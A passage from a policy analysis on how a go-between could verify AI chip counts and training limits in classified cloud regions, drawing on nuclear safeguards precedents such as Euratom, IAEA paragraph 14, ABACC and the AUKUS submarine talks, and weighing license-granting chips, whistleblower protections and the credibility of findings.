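Each total can carry at most 17 bits and each answer one bit, so the whole finding carries no more than 38 bits, whereas the region's signed chip reports could contain a million hidden bits.

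Staff who discovered a breach on day 3 would still have to wait until day 90 to report it. But staff leave the site each night, so a treaty could have the go-between phone the inspecting party every day with an agreed "all clear", which would add 90 bits per interval. The host state could block the call, but the inspecting party would then know within a day that something was wrong.

The go-between's mandate would also have to cover the other machines on the same top-secret networks, where the host state could otherwise move work.

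### Euratom: strong powers that stop at the military door

European governments have accepted nuclear inspectors from a shared body since the late 1950s. The *Euratom Treaty* set up the European Atomic Energy Community, and the treaty's safeguards chapter requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its owner declared (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016).

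The Commission recruits the inspectors. It consults a state before an inspector's first visit there, and that consultation covers all later visits. Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The state can send officials along, but they must not delay the inspectors. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for a compulsory order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Its sanctions against companies range from a warning to taking away their nuclear material.

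Those powers would make a go-between formidable, but Article 84 limits where they apply. Safeguards may not cover material that is undergoing special processing for defense, or that has been placed in a military establishment under an operational plan after that processing. Until the processing begins, inspectors must treat the material like any other, whatever its intended use. An equivalent rule for AI would let inspectors track a chip from the factory to the loading dock of a top-secret cloud region, but no further.

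Euratom is not the final authority either, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a separate agreement with Euratom and its member states. According to its preamble, in *Acuerdo Salvaguarda*, the states have given regulatory, executive and judicial powers to common institutions. The IAEA's standard agreement for individual states, which dates from the early 1970s, works on a similar principle. The state keeps the accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA makes full use of them but also takes its own measurements. If design information is especially sensitive, IAEA staff can examine it on the state's premises instead of taking it away.

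That last rule is a useful precedent for records that can't leave an air-gapped region. But it lets a foreign inspector read them on site, whereas a go-between would read them on the inspector's behalf.

### ABACC: each side's inspectors in the other's plants

Brazil and Argentina at first planned to have each country's nuclear commission inspect the other country, without creating a new organization, according to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*. They exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities and material in January 1991 and began improvised inspections before signing a formal agreement.

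Argentina and Brazil signed a bilateral agreement in July 1991 that set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA followed in December and took effect in March 1994, according to NTI. The improvised start is encouraging for AI because it suggests two governments can begin with simple exchanges while they negotiate the rest.

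ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil. Before a visit, the inspectors come to the agency for a briefing and collect their equipment and metal seals. The facility's operator accompanies them on site. Afterwards, they write a report and return the equipment, any unused seals, and any seals they removed from the facility. ABACC lists 77 facilities under safeguards, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, and inspects them jointly with the IAEA.

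Having each state's inspectors check the other state's facilities, as ABACC does, addresses the suspicion that a state will be too lenient when inspecting itself. But doing the same for classified clouds would put Chinese inspectors in Amazon's top-secret regions and American inspectors in China's equivalents. A go-between appeals to a host state because it keeps the other state's inspectors out.

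### Paragraph 14: report the total and keep the use secret

The standard IAEA agreement has a provision for military secrets. The agreement forbids nuclear weapons but allows some other military uses of nuclear material, and the usual example is a submarine reactor. Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use.

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It makes clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into weapons in the meantime.
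2. The two sides agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, how long or under what circumstances the safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
4. The safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reporting procedures, but its agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

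Tariq Rauf considers this a loophole. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (2026), he expects the submarine programs of Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium beyond the IAEA's accounting. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so if the total were 3,000 kilograms of that grade, a 1% error would be more than one bomb's worth.

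### The submarine talks in 2026

Nobody has yet shown that paragraph 14 works in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) examines an early case, the submarine program that Canada canceled in 1989. Australia may become the first state to complete a paragraph 14 arrangement.

Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The reactors will arrive as welded units, with enough weapon-grade fuel for each submarine's life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores, but Rauf asks whether it could reverse those commitments.

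In November 2025, Australia and the IAEA were still discussing the structure and content of their arrangement and voluntary transparency measures, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025). They had not finished by September 10, 2026. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain promised that any agreed arrangement would go to the IAEA's board "for appropriate action".

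Brazil is developing its own submarine and plans to fuel it with low-enriched uranium. Its counterpart to paragraph 14 is Article 13 ("Special Procedures") of the four-party agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted in its statement *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA are still working on those procedures. Rauf reports that the three have made more initial progress than the AUKUS partners, but that other governments still lack a clear understanding of the plans.

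China's reaction to AUKUS matters most for an AI treaty. In 2025, the IAEA circulated the summary of a workshop that China organized. The summary compared AUKUS and the peaceful use of nuclear energy to "a tiger and a cat" and questioned how paragraph 14 applied to the submarines. The AUKUS partners reply that every member state has a right to confidential talks with the IAEA, and that China is promoting a political narrative. The confidentiality that makes the arrangement acceptable to Australia therefore gives China grounds to distrust it, even with an established international agency as the go-between. A purely national body would probably face more suspicion.

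### Counting chips in total

A treaty could copy paragraph 14 by letting a state withdraw chips for classified work if it reported the total number and type. The total would reveal little about any particular operation. The inspecting party could check it with a simple balance:

**classified chips = chips acquired − exported − destroyed − counted at open sites**

Suppose a state has acquired 1.1 million chips and inspectors count one million of them at ordinary commercial data centers. The remaining 100,000 should be in the example region. But if the commercial count is off by half a percent, the estimate for the region is off by 5,000 chips, enough for the forbidden training run. At the 2% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 5,400 of the 1.1 million chips would also fail every 90 days, so inspectors would need good evidence of what happened to them.

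The balance also needs a reliable starting figure. The IAEA can follow uranium through a state's civilian industry before the navy takes it. Nobody has comparable records for AI chips, although Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers.

A total is also less informative for chips than for reactor fuel, because chips aren't used up and can start another training run when one finishes. Over a three-year working life, 5,000 chips could complete about 12 runs of the kind described earlier.

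A total would be more useful if the treaty also capped it. With a cap of 100,000 chips, the inspecting party would know that the state could do at most about 7 × 10²⁶ operations of classified training in 90 days. That is 70 times the EU's threshold, so a cap this high would limit classified training but wouldn't show that the state had stayed below the threshold.

### License-granting chips under watch

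Inspectors could also count AI chips when the chips receive their licenses. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which every AI chip would need an offline license that only a few of the host state's own chips could grant. The inspecting party would know which chips were the licensing chips and would watch all traffic to and from them, using a network tap or controls on physical access.

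The host state could license any chip, and the inspecting party would see every license but could not block any. If the declared region had 100,000 chips and 105,000 received licenses, the inspecting party would know that 5,000 were running somewhere else. The design therefore helps check that the declaration is complete without letting a rival stop a military's computers.

Sabotage would still be a danger, because an attack on a few chips could cut off licenses for all the others. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure storage, where the inspecting party can confirm that they are idle.

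In a top-secret region, the inspecting party first has to decide where to do the watching.

| | License-granting chips inside the region | License-granting chips at an unclassified site |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A go-between, or a sealed tap | The inspecting party's own staff |
| When an extra license comes to light | Up to 90 days later | Immediately |
| After a power failure | The region can get new licenses in seconds | The region uses spare licenses or waits for a delivery |
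| What the inspecting party sees | A total for the interval | Each chip's identity and allowance |

Monitoring evidence has to cross the boundary only if the chips are inside, and the inspecting party then has to trust the go-between or the tap. Evidence about chips outside can stay there because numbered licenses travel only inward.

The unclassified site looks better on balance, although it would also leak some information. A defense ministry that suddenly ordered thousands of extra licenses might reveal that it was preparing for an operation. It could avoid this by ordering the same number every interval, whether it needed them or not.

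The host state might also copy the keys before monitoring began and grant licenses in secret. The license-granting chips should therefore create their keys only after both sides have sealed the chips, as the designers of the test-ban seismometers required. Protecting a dozen chips this way is far more realistic than protecting 100,000. But every AI chip would also need firmware that accepted only those dozen keys, and a state that controlled its chipmakers could order a version that accepted other keys.

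### Who could do the job today?

No existing body checks chips in a classified region on behalf of a rival state. Several organizations already do part of the work.

| Body | What its staff may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI testing institutes | Companies' models, sometimes before release, and classified information if cleared | Selected findings, within secrecy law and agreements with companies |
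| AI companies' cleared engineers | The parts of a classified deployment that they help to run | Nothing classified without the government's permission |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee could see | Their own reports, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings, with possible redactions and delays |

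The testing institutes come closest to being a go-between. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, and its staff can obtain security clearance. But they study what models can do and do not count chips or audit data centers. They also work for one state, so another state would see them as part of the host's government.

The US nuclear agency has already shown how cleared staff can share a limited finding with people outside a classified environment. In 2024, its specialists tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment. They later gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic had good reason to trust the agency because both wanted the filter to work, whereas a treaty partner would receive findings from an agency with a reason to mislead it.

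Cleared engineers have the access a go-between would need. When OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, it said its own cleared engineers would help run them. These engineers would probably notice a large undeclared training run on the systems they maintained. But Americans with clearances sign lifelong secrecy agreements, and telling a foreign inspector about the run could be a crime.

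Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside AI companies, but nothing in their agreements gives them access to a government's classified systems. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company compared them to resident bank examiners and gave up any veto over their reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

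A treaty would need to combine an engineer's access with an evaluator's right to publish. The host state could redact any explanation attached to the finding, but it could not change or withhold its answers. This promise would be harder to enforce against a defense ministry than against a company, because the ministry can classify the whole finding.

### Why would a rival believe it?

The host state clears the staff, pays them and can prosecute them. If it wanted to cheat, it could order them to report that all was well. If the inspecting party would receive an "all clear" whether or not the state was cheating, the report is not evidence that the state is complying.

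A simple calculation shows how much depends on independence. Let *p* be the inspecting party's suspicion, before it reads the finding, that the host state is cheating. Let *d* be the chance that the go-between would discover the cheating, and *i* the chance that it would report what it had discovered. If an honest state always passes, a clean finding reduces the suspicion to

***p*(1 − *di*) ÷ (1 − *pdi*)**

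Suppose *p* is 20% and *d* is 95%.

| Chance that the go-between would report a breach | Suspicion after a clean finding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 1.2% |

Better technology can't make up for a go-between that is under orders to report falsely. If the chance of an honest report is 50%, even perfect detection lowers the remaining suspicion only from 11.6% to 11.1%. Ten years of clean findings could still leave the inspecting party's suspicion at about 11%, because a go-between under orders this quarter will probably be under orders next quarter too.

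A treaty would therefore have to make it harder for the host state to control what the go-between reports.

#### Mixed staffing

Having an inspector from the other side present at every check would do more for credibility than any of the technical measures. Aarne and Petrie propose this for factories that make treaty hardware, with perhaps one person from each major bloc on site at any time. They would also screen the factory's staff for links to intelligence agencies. But a top-secret cloud region holds military secrets rather than a factory's commercial ones, so many governments would refuse to admit a rival's inspector on any terms.

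Foreign inspectors could check a data center before it holds classified data. The IAEA checks nuclear plants during construction for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI data centers. Before a new cloud region is switched on, inspectors could walk through it, count the server halls and trace the cables. The host state would worry that they might plant listening devices. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built such devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow.

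#### Equipment from the other side

The go-between could use cameras, seals and verifiers that the inspecting party had built. To hide a violation, its staff would then have to defeat that equipment as well as lie. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not open. They would not extend this to the processor that enforces the rules, because the designer could hide a flaw in it that restricted the other side's chips.

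The owner would want to test what it had been given. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining one device in every thousand. If a supplier had tampered with 1,000 devices, random tests at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, rising to 99% for 5,000 devices. The tests would be much less likely to catch a single rigged verifier, so the host state would have to take the verifier apart or keep it in a room from which it could not transmit.

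Foreign equipment makes false evidence harder to produce, but the host's staff still decide where to point the camera. Such equipment protects better against a few corrupt employees than against a whole government.

#### Reciprocity

Each state could run its own go-between under identical rules. That would make the treaty fairer, but having two bodies, each controlled by the state it inspects, would be no more informative than having one. Reciprocity helped Brazil and Argentina because their inspectors crossed the border. Without cross-border inspections, reciprocity mainly discourages excessive demands, since each side has to grant the same access it asks for.

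#### Protected whistleblowing

Employees who know the truth could contradict a false finding. Baker and colleagues propose letting them read some of their employer's claims and meet the inspecting party regularly in person, so that the host state could not easily cut off contact. For the example region, an interviewer could show an engineer the six-line finding and ask only whether any line was false, which would limit the answer to one bit of information.

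Rewards might encourage disclosure. Wasil and colleagues describe a US program that pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million for reporting misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, after their reports led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. But a treaty would still need a domestic law making the narrow disclosure legal, because no reward is likely to compensate an engineer for a long prison sentence.

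A violation is also more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people, including 85 core contributors, whom OpenAI credited for work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people, 57% with 85, and below 10% with ten. A secret military project would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, and AI automation could shrink the team. The go-between's nine staff would therefore be especially valuable witnesses, but the host state would also put the most pressure on them.

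#### Intelligence

The inspecting party can also check the finding against what it learns from spies and satellites. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself. Analysts can test a precise finding. If the go-between reports 100,000 chips but analysts estimate 130,000 from the site's electricity use, they know to investigate the difference.

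If the go-between were caught in one clear lie, all its earlier findings would be discredited, so the host state has a reason to let it report honestly. But a government that learned of the lie from a spy might not be able to present the evidence without exposing the spy. China and the United States could each act on their own intelligence, while smaller treaty members would have to decide which of the two to believe.

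A host state that will not admit foreign inspectors to its classified region could still let them inspect the building before it opens, watch the license-granting chips at an unclassified site, and interview the go-between's staff in person at each contact. These measures would all make a false report riskier without showing the classified work to a rival's inspectors.
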